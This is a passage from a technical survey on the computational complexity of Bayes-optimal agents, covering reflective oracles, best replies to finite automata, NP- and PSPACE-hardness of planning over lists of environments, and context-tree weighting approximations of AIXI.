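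The next step is to show that the class contains a Bayes mixture. The obvious formula for the mixture's conditional probabilities divides by a number that, for some priors, a machine can approximate only from below. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor describe a way around this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They use a machine Q that refers to its own completed measure ζ. In the notation for environments, Q prints percept e after history h and action a with probability

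Σ w(ν) · ν(hae) / ζ(h).

A program can contain its own text, so Q can query O about itself to find ζ(h) without running itself. The definition is not circular, since ζ(h) concerns only earlier percepts. The probabilities add up to at most one, and O distributes any remaining probability, so ζ(hae) is at least Σ w(ν) · ν(hae). If the prior weights sum to one, nothing is left to distribute and ζ is exactly the Bayes mixture.

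It remains to find an optimal policy for ζ. With a computable discount, a machine with access to O can approximate the values V(hα) and V(hβ) of two actions to any precision, but it cannot always tell whether they are equal. Leike and colleagues leave the comparison to the oracle. They build a machine T that prints 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(hα) − V(hβ)).

To do this, T draws a random number between 0 and 1 bit by bit and refines its estimate of the formula until one is clearly larger. The policy then queries O on whether T prints 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If the values of α and β are 0.61 and 0.60, the probability is 0.505 and the answer is certainly yes. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are optimal. One query therefore gives an exactly optimal action without detecting ties. With more than two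 actions, the policy compares them in pairs.

The adversary from the previous section no longer leads to a contradiction. Let π be this Bayes-optimal policy, and let μ be the environment that samples an action from π at each step and gives reward 1 if the agent's action differs from the sampled one. μ is in the class. If π takes α with probability r, its expected reward at that step is 2r(1 − r), which is at most 1/2. Always taking the action less likely under π would give an expected reward of at least 1/2. So π can be optimal in μ only if r = 1/2.

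In the mixture, the oracle sets r so that both actions have the same value. Suppose μ has posterior weight 0.98, an environment in which only α gives reward 1 has weight 0.02, and only the next reward counts. Then α has value 0.98(1 − r) + 0.02 and β has value 0.98r. β would be better if r were 1, and α would be better if r were 0, so the only consistent value is r ≈ 0.51, which gives both actions value 0.5.

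For a deterministic policy computable with O, the original adversary is still in the class and the argument against near-optimality still works. No such policy is ε-optimal for the class for any ε below 1, so the randomness is essential. The randomness also explains why an impossibility theorem by the economist John Nachbar does not apply to the class. The theorem requires, among other things, that each randomised policy in a class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the randomised policy chooses with more than some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that this condition fails here, using a policy that, at step t, does the opposite of what O answers about machine number t.

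### A reflective oracle that is limit computable

The fixed-point theorem does not provide a way to find an oracle. Leike and colleagues therefore search for one through finite approximations. Put all queries in a list. A partial oracle of level k gives the first k queries answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search works as follows:

1. To test a partial oracle, run the machines in its k queries for k steps on every possible sequence of coin flips. Stop any run that makes a query outside the first k, and lower the answer probabilities slightly to allow for rounding. This gives lower bounds on the probabilities of printing 0 and 1. Reject the partial oracle if these bounds contradict one of its answers.
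2. If it passes, look for a partial oracle of level k + 1 that also passes and changes each earlier answer probability by at most 2^(−k−1).
3. If there is none, go back and try another partial oracle at an earlier level.

Rounding any reflective oracle gives partial oracles that pass at every level, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The partial oracle at each level therefore eventually stops changing, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

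With this oracle, the probability that the Bayes-optimal policy takes action α equals the probability that the oracle answers yes to a single query, so it is limit computable. For AIXI's environment class, limit computability holds in general only for ε-optimal policies.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could compute the oracle's answer probability for a query about itself to within 1/3 and then do the opposite with certainty. Machines using the limit computable oracle cannot solve the halting problem, because a solution would let them compute that oracle's answer probabilities and contradict it in the same way.

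### Larger alphabets and unknown games

The 2016 construction encodes all actions and percepts in binary. Wyeth and colleagues extend it to any finite set of symbols, which requires a stricter definition. For example, if a machine that should print one of three symbols never halts, thresholds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are each possible separately, but they add up to 1.2. The new definition therefore requires the thresholds to sum to one, and the search for a limit computable oracle includes extra tests for this. The symbols also have types, so that a single oracle can complete both action probabilities for policies and percept probabilities for environments, because separate oracles would have to answer queries about each other.

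The paper covers extensive-form games, in which players act repeatedly and may observe different things. Combining a game in the class with the other players' policies gives an environment that is also in the class. A player can therefore start without knowing the rules, or even that there are other players.

The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, a result the 2016 paper did not fully prove. In an unknown game they may not, because their prior can make exploration look too dangerous. Players do converge to approximate equilibrium in unknown games if they use Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and follows that environment's optimal policy for a while.

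### Predictors and agents that model themselves

Kusum uses the fact that the class contains its own predictor to study rules that describe only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The class contains a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a fixed number of bits. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, so this bound applies to the even bits alone. If the bound is 50 bits, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this rule.

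*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper, applies such classes to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The paper proves that, with a reflective oracle, a universe containing one or more of these Bayes-optimal agents is in the class if the rest of the universe is computable with the same oracle.

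The paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor oracle, which answers questions about a mixture over machines that use this same oracle. The two oracles have different limitations:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does machine T print 1 with probability above p? | Does the mixture give the next bit a probability above p? |
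| Runs that never halt | the oracle assigns their probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | they add nothing to the mixture |
| Priors | agents may have different priors | all agents share one prior |
| Oracle calls | unlimited | each machine must set a limit for each output bit before its first call |
| Planning | exact, with an infinite horizon | approximate, over finitely many steps |

The limit on calls rules out exact planning because comparing action values exactly can require infinitely many calls. Instead, the paper's agents plan more steps ahead and with smaller errors as time passes. These agents also belong to universes in their own class.

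### The choice of oracle and the cost of computing it

Reflective oracles are not unique, and the choice of oracle can change the Bayes-optimal action. Suppose a machine T never halts and has prior weight 0.9. One reflective oracle can complete T into an environment where action α always gives reward 1 and action β always gives reward 0, while another can do the reverse. The value of α is then at least 0.9 under the first oracle and at most 0.1 under the second. The effect is smaller when the prior gives most of its weight to machines that halt.

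Reflective oracles also differ in computational power. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any measure, computable or not, some reflective oracle makes it computable. For instance, an oracle can assign outputs to a machine that never halts, and those outputs can be the answers to the halting problem. Limit computability therefore holds only for suitably chosen oracles. Every reflective oracle makes some measures computable that are not computable without an oracle. It is an open question whether any single such measure is computable with every reflective oracle.

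All the agents must also use the same oracle, or their policies may fall outside each other's classes. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for an agent modelling itself or for members of a common culture.

The search for an oracle has no useful time bound. At level 10 there are about 10³⁰ partial oracles, and no algorithm can determine in general when the answers have settled. Stopping the search after a computable number of steps gives a computable policy π, possibly randomised. But the class also contains a computable environment that computes π's action probabilities and gives a reward of 1 only for the less likely action. In that environment π receives at most 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that knows the rule receives 1. By the exploration argument from the previous section, after some histories the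 mixture predicts these rewards almost perfectly, and π then falls short of the optimal value by nearly 1/2. Therefore no computable policy, even a randomised one, is ε-optimal for this class for any ε below 1/2.

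## Finite automata and context trees

An agent that faces one known finite automaton can compute an exactly optimal policy in polynomial time. If the agent knows only that the automaton is on some finite list, computing an optimal policy is NP-hard. Context-tree weighting makes learning computationally efficient for a very large class of models, but it does not reduce the computation needed for planning.

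### The best reply to one known automaton

A finite automaton has finitely many states. Its current state q determines its output f(q), and the agent's action a then moves it to a new state τ(q, a). An agent that knows these rules and the starting state always knows the current state.

Game theorists use such automata to model players with limited memory. Ariel Rubinstein's chapter *Complexity Considerations* gives the best reply for discounted repeated games. If u(f(q), a) is the agent's payoff in one round and γ the discount factor, the best total payoff from state q satisfies

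V(q) = maxₐ [ u(f(q), a) + γ · V(τ(q, a)) ].

This is the optimality equation of an MDP whose states are the automaton's states. Linear programming solves it in polynomial time. The solution assigns one action to each state, so the best reply is an automaton and needs no more states than the opponent.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector against a cooperator, who gets 0. Tit-for-tat has two states, one in which it cooperates next and one in which it defects next. With γ = 0.9 their values are 30 and 27:

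- In the first state, cooperating gives 3 + 0.9 · 30 = 30, and defecting gives 4 + 0.9 · 27 = 28.3.
- In the second, cooperating gives 0 + 0.9 · 30 = 27, and defecting gives 1 + 0.9 · 27 = 25.3.

The best reply always cooperates. For γ below 1/3 it always defects.

An agent facing several known opponents tracks them all in a product MDP, which has one state for each combination of the opponents' states. This also works for opponents that remember the last κ rounds, with those rounds as the state. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that some best reply to such opponents uses only the same κ rounds, so a longer memory doesn't help. The number of states grows quickly with κ. In a game with two players and two actions each, remembering ten rounds takes 4¹⁰ states, about a million.

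The opponent may also randomise its moves, provided that the agent can still read its state from the history. Wang and Lin (2019) show in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that a deterministic best reply exists for long-run average payoffs if the opponent gives every move a positive probability. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after it alone defected, 0.5 after it alone cooperated and 0.1 after mutual defection. Always cooperating is a best reply and earns the agent 2 per round and the opponent 3.67, whereas always defecting would earn the agent 1.67.

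If the automaton moves at random between states that the agent cannot see, the problem becomes a POMDP and these results do not apply. Fortnow and Whang give a probabilistic automaton against which no strategy is optimal for long-run average payoff, even in Matching Pennies, where the agent wins a round by matching its opponent's move.

### A list of automata that encodes a formula

Now let the agent have a list of automata and a prior over them. Take a logical formula with variables x₁, …, xₙ and clauses C₁, …, Cₘ. A clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables) joined by "or", so one true literal satisfies it. Build one automaton for each clause:

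1. At step i, the agent's action sets the variable xᵢ to true or false.
2. The automaton counts the steps and remembers whether any action so far has made its clause true. This takes at most 2n states.
3. Every percept is blank, with reward 0, until step n. The reward at step n is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise.

The task is trivial if the agent knows the clause, since it can make one literal true and collect the reward. Under a uniform prior over the m automata, the agent learns nothing before its last action, so a deterministic policy is a sequence of n actions that assigns true or false to each variable. The policy's value over n undiscounted steps is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. The Bayes-optimal value is therefore the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It equals 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so computing it is NP-hard.

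Here is a small instance with three variables and four clauses:

- A: x or y
- B: not x, or z
- C: not y, or z
- D: not z

To satisfy D, the agent must make z false. B and C then require x and y to be false, which makes A false, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Setting all three variables to true satisfies A, B and C. The Bayes-optimal value is 3/4, although an agent that knew its automaton would get 1 in every case.

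The problem is in NP for any list of deterministic automata. A deterministic policy produces exactly one history against each automaton, so with m automata and n steps it makes at most m · n choices, and a table of these choices is a short certificate. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) treat this result more generally. Choosing a deterministic POMDP at random from a list gives another deterministic POMDP with a random starting state, and planning in this class over a given number of steps is NP-complete. They prove that it stays NP-complete when the agent maximises its reward in the worst environment on the list instead of its average reward over the list. For lists of MDPs with random transitions, the worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete.

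### How close a fast algorithm can get

Suppose every clause has three literals with different variables. A clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so random actions satisfy it with probability 7/8. Random actions therefore have value 7/8 in any such mixture.

A deterministic policy can match this. At each step it calculates the expected reward of each action, clause by clause, as if all later actions were random, and takes the action with the higher value. The expected reward never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses.

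This method can miss the optimum because it ranks actions by the average outcome of their continuations. One example is a formula with shorter clauses: "not x", "x or y", "x or z" and "x or w". Making x true satisfies three clauses for certain. Making x false satisfies one for certain and each of the others with probability 1/2, or 2.5 on average. The method therefore makes x true and satisfies 3/4 of the clauses, but making x false and the other variables true satisfies all of them.

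No polynomial-time method does much better than 7/8 on every list, unless P = NP. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad, 2001) proves that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. The argument uses a randomised checker that reads only three bits of a long written proof and rejects just one of their eight possible combinations, so each possible check acts as a clause with three literals. A correct proof passes every check, while any purported proof of a false statement passes at most slightly more than 7/8 of them.

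Two limits on Bayes-optimal planning follow:

- **Actions.** Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm always found actions within 1/8 − δ of the optimal value, for some fixed δ > 0. For a satisfiable formula its actions would satisfy at least 7/8 + δ of the clauses. For a formula of the second kind with ε < δ, no actions can. Counting the satisfied clauses would therefore distinguish the two kinds. Random actions already come within 1/8.
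- **Values.** An estimate of the optimal value with an error of at most some fixed c < 1/16 would also distinguish them, because it would be above 15/16 in the first case and, for small enough ε, below 15/16 in the second. Always answering 15/16 already gives an error of at most 1/16.

Both limits require a horizon that grows with the formula. For a fixed geometric discount and a fixed ε, the effective horizon is constant. Searching every future up to that depth then takes time polynomial in the size of the list, although the constant factor is usually far too large to be practical. Computing the exact discounted value remains NP-hard, because the reward at step n still has nonzero weight.

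### Which quantities make the problem hard

Economists and computer scientists studied these questions for repeated games around 1990 and found that the answers depend on the number of opponents, the number of automata in the prior, and the number of states allowed in the reply.

Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that finding a best reply to several opponents with known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is hard otherwise. The difficulty can come from the size of the product MDP, which tracks all the opponents' states together. Three opponents with ten states each give 1,000 combinations, and twenty give 10²⁰.

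*The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a single opponent whose automaton is uncertain. Finding a best reply is hard, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one. The clause automata illustrate this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent defects for n rounds while it reads the agent's moves as true or false. It then cooperates forever if its clause is true and defects forever if not. The agent's best continuation is to defect, which earns 4 per round if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects. If at most a fraction s of the clauses can be true together, the best long-run average is 1 + 3s, which is 3.25 for the four clauses A to D.

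Ben-Porath also proved that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of possible automata is fixed in advance, even when the agent is uncertain about the payoffs. For deterministic automata, this again follows from the product MDP. After any history, each automaton on the list is either ruled out or in a known state. With N automata of k states each, the agent can be in at most (k + 1)ᴺ situations, and each situation determines the posterior. For k = 10, this is 1,331 situations with three automata and about 7 · 10²⁰ with twenty. Limiting the size of the opponent's automaton also fixes N, but N can be enormous. With two actions per player, there are 312.5 million ways to fill in the table of a five-state automaton.

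*On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) studies the third quantity. According to the summary in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996), designing the best automaton becomes harder as the limit on its states tightens. If the reply may have as many states as the opponent, the solution of the MDP fits within the limit. With fewer states, the reply must treat some of the opponent's states alike, and finding the best way to do so is a combinatorial problem. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* lists the problem with a limit on states as NP-complete.

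Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton against which having one state too few can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. It works like a combination lock, defecting until the agent has played a secret sequence and then cooperating for as long as the agent defects. Suppose the sequence is "cooperate, cooperate, defect". A three-state agent can play it and then defect forever, which earns 4 per round in the long run. A two-state agent with the automaton's defections as its only input soon repeats its moves, and none of the patterns it can produce contains the sequence, so it earns at most 1 per round.

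Limited memory can also make randomisation useful. Wang and Lin show that in a tournament against several opponents, the best strategy that remembers only one round may have to randomise. With discounting and unlimited memory, a Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomise, because it can use the history to tell its opponents apart.

### The class of all finite automata

A mixture can give every finite automaton a positive weight. An algorithm can list the automata, so the mixture is computable if the weights are, as with the listable classes discussed earlier. However, the mixture is not a finite-state machine.

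Suppose the automata print zeros and ones. After t zeros, the mixture assigns another zero a probability below 1, because some automaton prints exactly t zeros and then a one. This probability converges to 1 as t grows, because the automaton that prints only zeros keeps a positive weight. A finite-state machine reading an endless run of zeros eventually repeats its states, so its predictions take only finitely many values. If those values are all below 1, they can't converge to 1, so no finite-state machine can reproduce the mixture's predictions.

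No finite automaton is a Bayes-optimal policy for this class either. Let π be a policy with s states. The adversary from the proof that no AIXI is computable gives reward 0 until the agent departs from π and reward 1 from then on. A copy of π and one extra state are enough to implement it, so it is an automaton with s + 1 states and belongs to the class. The earlier proof then applies unchanged. The second adversary, which rewards each departure from π separately, requires only a copy of π, so with geometric discounting no deterministic finite automaton is ε-optimal after every history, for any ε below 1.

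This differs from the case of a single known automaton, where the reply is as simple as the opponent. Even in that case, as Zame and Nachbar point out, there may be no automaton that can find the reply.

Learning which automaton one faces can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang prove that some computable strategy eventually plays optimally, in terms of long-run averages, against every finite automaton. The guarantee is only eventual because some opponents punish an early mistake forever. But for any strategy and any n, there is an n-state combination lock that the strategy does not open in its first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. For n = 31 that is more than a billion rounds, during which the agent earns at most 1 per round instead of 4. An agent with a fixed discount factor may be right not to search for the combination, since the reward would come too late to matter. In Matching Pennies a polynomial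 number of rounds is enough, because every move the opponent makes has a winning reply, so the opponent cannot punish the agent.

Mor and colleagues avoid the locks by restricting the class of opponents. Each opponent has a cycle of agreed moves and one simple punishment for leaving it. Fewer than 24Q³ such automata have Q states. For Q = 10, that is fewer than 24,000 automata, while ten-state automata in general have about 10²³ transition tables. They argue that an agent can identify its opponent in polynomial time by going through the list of possible automata. Exact Bayes-optimal planning can still be hard when the list is short, since the clause example needs only one automaton per clause.

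### Exact mixtures over context trees

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, updates a mixture of variable-order Markov models without updating each model separately. Each model predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, and the number of bits it uses depends on their values.

A context-tree model is a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and follows the branch for the most recent bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf has its own estimate of the next bit. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed that context so far, the estimated probability of a one is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and the number of trees of depth at most 20 has more than 150,000 digits.

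The algorithm stores one full tree of depth D and computes two numbers at each node n. The first, K(n), is the probability that the estimate above gives to all the bits seen in that node's context. The second is the weighted probability

P(n) = ½ · K(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. At depth D, P(n) is just K(n). The first term stands for the models that stop at n, the second for those that continue. Multiplying out the products gives one term for every combination of subtrees. As *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* shows, P at the root is therefore exactly the Bayes mixture over all trees of depth at most D. The weight of a tree is 2⁻ᶜ, where c is its number of nodes minus the number of leaves at depth D, so smaller trees get more weight.

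For depth 1 there are only two trees, each with weight 1/2. Suppose the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the bit before them was 1.

- The tree with a single leaf gives the four bits probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/128.
- The tree with two leaves sees two zeros after ones and two ones after zeros. It gives them probability (1/2 · 3/4)² = 9/64.

The mixture gives ½ · 3/128 + ½ · 9/64 = 21/256, and the two-leaf tree now has posterior weight 6/7. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1/2 under the single leaf and 5/6 under the two-leaf tree, so it is 11/14, or about 0.79, under the mixture.

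A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, so an update at depth 20 changes 21 nodes. An agent can use the method by encoding percepts as bits and treating actions as context, which the tree does not predict. If the program creates nodes only when it needs them, their number after t steps is at most proportional to t · D times the number of bits per percept, which in practice is far below 2ᴰ.

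### Planning with context trees

Predicting with the mixture takes little compute, but expectimax planning still requires comparing futures, and each simulated percept changes the weights and the leaf estimates. With eight-bit percepts and a context tree of depth 20, predicting a single ten-step future takes only 1,680 node updates. If there are two actions, the full ten-step expectimax tree has 512¹⁰ branches, about 10²⁷.

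Joel Veness and colleagues therefore combined context-tree weighting with sampling in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the full expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures from the mixture, averages the rewards that follow each action, and takes more samples of actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) calls MC-AIXI-CTW the first tractable approximation of AIXI.

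Sampling futures does not make planning easy in the worst case. A mixture of clause automata is easy to sample from, but if a polynomial number of samples always led to actions with value clearly above 7/8 of the optimum, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm.

Context trees of depth D also cannot model some simple automata. For example, a lamp is a two-state automaton if one action toggles it and another checks whether it is on. If the agent toggles the lamp many times without checking, the last D bits of the history no longer determine whether it is on, so no context tree of depth D can predict the result of a check.

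Much of the later work extended the class of models and kept the same search method. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) applies context-tree weighting to logical statements about the history instead of raw bits. A statement such as "the number of presses since the last check is even" would solve the lamp problem. The resulting agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, selects its statements at the start and keeps them. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, which described Φ-AIXI-CTW as the best approximation of AIXI at the time, allows new statements to be added while the agent is running.

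Kim and Lee dropped the search in 2026. Their agent, AIQI-CTW, also uses context-tree weighting, but it is model-free and predicts the return that follows an action instead of simulating future percepts. It takes much less time per decision than MC-AIXI-CTW. However, its returns come from its own past behaviour, so its choice does not approximate the expectimax calculation for a mixture of environments.

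## Finite lists of decision processes over a fixed number of steps

In this section, an agent has a prior over a finite list of POMDPs and maximises its total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, k. An algorithm can compute the agent's Bayes-optimal value and actions exactly. The problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every model on the list is an MDP whose state the agent sees. Solving a single known MDP takes only polynomial time.

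### Turning a list into one POMDP

Suppose that n POMDPs share the same actions and observations, and that model i has prior weight wᵢ. (Any reward the agent sees counts as part of the observation.) One larger POMDP can replace the list:

- Its states are the pairs (i, q), where q is a state of model i. They form a disjoint union, with a separate copy of the states for each model.
- At the start, it draws model i with probability wᵢ, and then a starting state of that model.
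- In state (i, q), every action has the same effects as in state q of model i, and i never changes.

Once model i is drawn, the process behaves exactly like that model, so the larger POMDP gives every history the same probability as the Bayes mixture. A policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for the list exactly when it is optimal for the larger POMDP. Bovy and colleagues call this larger POMDP a hidden mixture. Five models with 20 states each give a POMDP with 100 states, so the translation takes little computation.

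Pascal, Akian and colleagues use the same construction for MDPs whose states the agent sees. Only i is then hidden, so the belief consists of n weights, one for each model.

### One known MDP

If the list contains a single MDP, the best total reward from state q with k steps left is

Vₖ(q) = maxₐ [ R(q, a) + Σ T(q′ | q, a) · Vₖ₋₁(q′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states q′ and V₀ = 0. An algorithm fills in a table of these values, starting from the last step. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, the table has 5,000 entries and takes about 2.5 million multiplications.

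*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in a known MDP is complete for P. Parallel processors are therefore unlikely to make planning much faster in general, although they do when the MDP has no randomness.

Polynomial time here assumes that the input lists every state, but n two-valued variables can describe 2ⁿ states. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for such descriptions, even finding a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum takes more than polynomial time.

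In a POMDP the value depends on the belief instead of the state. Different histories can lead to different beliefs, so a table of values may need exponentially many entries.

### Polynomial memory is enough

Expectimax can avoid storing this table by recomputing values when it needs them. For each state q, let u(q) be the probability that the observations so far occur and the current state is q, given the agent's actions. After action a and observation o, the new weights are

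uₐₒ(q′) = Σ u(q) · T(o, q′ | q, a),

summed over q. This is the belief update without the division. The best remaining reward, multiplied by the probability of the history, is

Wₖ(u) = maxₐ [ Σ u(q) · R(q, a) + Σₒ Wₖ₋₁(uₐₒ) ],

with W₀ = 0.

The algorithm searches depth first, and for each step of the current history it stores a record of one set of weights, one running total and the best total so far. With 10 states, 3 actions, 4 observations and 20 steps, there are about 4 · 10²¹ branches, but the algorithm stores only 20 records at a time.

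The numbers also stay short. If C is a common denominator of all the probabilities and rewards, the weights after j steps have denominator Cʲ⁺¹, whose length grows linearly with j. The algorithm therefore computes the exact value in polynomial memory and can compare it with any threshold, even if the two are equal. It can also find an optimal action after any given history. Writing out the whole policy could take exponential space, because a policy needs an action for every history.

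The proof needs a unary horizon, because the algorithm keeps a record for each of the k steps. PSPACE-hardness still holds with a binary horizon, since converting unary to binary is easy, but Brice and colleagues know of no result that establishes the exact complexity.

### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved hardness by encoding quantified formulas such as

there is x₁ such that for all x₂ there is x₃ such that … all the clauses C₁, …, Cₘ are true.

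Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The POMDP for a formula works as follows:

1. It draws one of the m clauses at random and hides it from the agent.
2. It goes through the variables in order. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable, and a coin flip sets each "for all" variable. The agent sees the coin flips.
3. At the end, the reward is 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise.

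The state only has to record the clause, the step, the latest coin flip and whether the clause is true yet, so the number of states is polynomial. The agent learns nothing about the clause before the end, so a policy can set each existential variable using earlier coin flips but not the clause.

If the formula is true, some policy makes every clause true for all coin flips, and the optimal value is 1. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause false for at least one sequence of coin flips. With u "for all" variables, that clause and that sequence occur together with probability 1/(m · 2ᵘ), so the optimal value is at most 1 − 1/(m · 2ᵘ). Solving the threshold problem for this number therefore decides whether the formula is true.

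For example, take the formula "there is x such that for all y there is z" with three clauses:

- A: x or y
- B: y or z
- C: not y, or not z

The agent can make all the clauses true by making x true and giving z the opposite value to y, so the optimal value is 1. If the agent had to choose z before seeing y, one outcome of the coin flip would make B or C false, and the optimal value would be 5/6.

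The clause automata of the previous section had no coin flips, so a policy produced only one history against each automaton. Here a policy must handle 2ᵘ sequences of coin flips, so a table of its choices is no longer a short certificate.

### Lists of MDPs with visible states

Planning is still hard when the agent can observe the state but does not know the model. Chades, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) proved in *MOMDPs* that finite-horizon planning for a list of MDPs with a prior is PSPACE-complete. They call this problem a hidden-model MDP and apply it to managing the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia.

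A small change to the formula construction proves hardness. The new construction has one MDP for each clause, with states that show only the step and the latest coin flip, plus a state called "won". In the MDP for clause j, the process moves to "won" and gives a reward of 1 as soon as a variable's value makes clause j true. Otherwise it continues to the next variable.

If the process has not reached "won", the agent can now infer that the hidden clause is not true yet. This does not help, because the agent's later choices matter only in that case, and it can plan for that case from the start. The optimal value is again 1 exactly when the formula is true.

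The proof needs MDPs with more and more states. If the number of states and actions is fixed and the rewards are the same in all models, the posterior depends only on how many times each transition has occurred. The algorithm can then store one value for each table of counts instead of one for each history, so its running time grows only polynomially with the number of steps and models. For example, two states and two actions give eight kinds of transition, and over 20 steps there are about 3.1 million tables of counts, compared with 10¹² histories.

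### Actions that only gather information

Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary (2007), in *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes*, considered actions that produce observations but do not change the world, so the hidden state is fixed, like the identity of the true model on a list. They proved that planning over a short horizon is still PSPACE-complete.

If the observations are reliable, the problem is only NP-complete. Suppose a machine has one of eight possible faults, and the fault fully determines each test's yes-or-no result. A policy then produces one history for each fault, so a tree with at most eight leaves describes it. Finding the best tree can still be difficult. Three tests are enough if each halves the remaining possibilities, but seven may be needed if each checks for a single fault. Sabbadin and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a fixed fraction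 of the optimal value, unless P = NP.

### Planning for the worst model

A prior may be hard to justify, and a policy with a good average can do badly in one of the models. The worst-case problem drops the prior and looks for the policy π that maximises

minᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π) is the value of π in model i. Here randomisation can help. In the following one-step problem, adapted from an example by Brice and colleagues, the agent does not know which of two models is true:

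| Action | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.6 | 0.9 |

No single action guarantees more than 0.6. Choosing between c and d with equal probability guarantees 0.75, although neither action is best in either model. A Bayesian agent with equal prior weights also gets an average of 0.75, but can do so by always taking c.

Bovy and colleagues use the minimax theorem for finite games to connect the two problems. There are finitely many deterministic policies over k steps, so the worst-case problem is a finite game between the agent and an adversary who chooses the model. The value of this game equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value under any prior. In the example, equal weights are the worst prior for the agent. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, action c would be worth 0.78. A policy that is Bayes-optimal for the worst prior may not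 solve the worst-case problem. Always taking c is Bayes-optimal under equal weights, but it guarantees only 0.6.

With n models, the agent never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. It can draw one of them at the start and follow it to the end. To prove this, Brice and colleagues represent each policy by a point whose n coordinates are its values in the n models. The points for randomised policies are weighted averages of the points for deterministic ones. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 deterministic policies are enough to reach any such point. Some point with the highest minimum coordinate lies on the boundary, where n policies are enough.

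The depth-first algorithm keeps only the best continuation after each history. This doesn't work for the worst-case problem, because one continuation may be better in model 1 and another in model 2, and the right choice depends on the rest of the policy. Brice and colleagues therefore let the algorithm guess n deterministic policies, one action at a time. After completing a continuation, it keeps the n values and erases the actions. Finally, it checks whether some mixture of the n policies reaches the threshold in every model. By Savitch's theorem, a systematic search can replace the guesses and still use polynomial memory, so the worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete too.

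A faster algorithm, which may use exponential memory, discards a continuation if another is at least as good in every model. In a robot-navigation problem with 48 states and two possible starting positions, it took 0.02 seconds for two steps and 914 seconds for six, so each extra step multiplied the time by about 14 on average. The number of states mattered less. The algorithm solved a problem with 574 states and 35 possible starting states over five steps in 13 minutes, but the longest horizon it solved in any test was seven steps.

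### Classes that are closed under mixture

Some kinds of POMDP are easier than the general case when the model is known. Bovy and colleagues asked whether they remain easier when the agent knows only a list of possible models. They call a class closed under hidden mixtures if drawing a model at random from any finite list of its members, without telling the agent which was drawn, gives a process that is also in the class.

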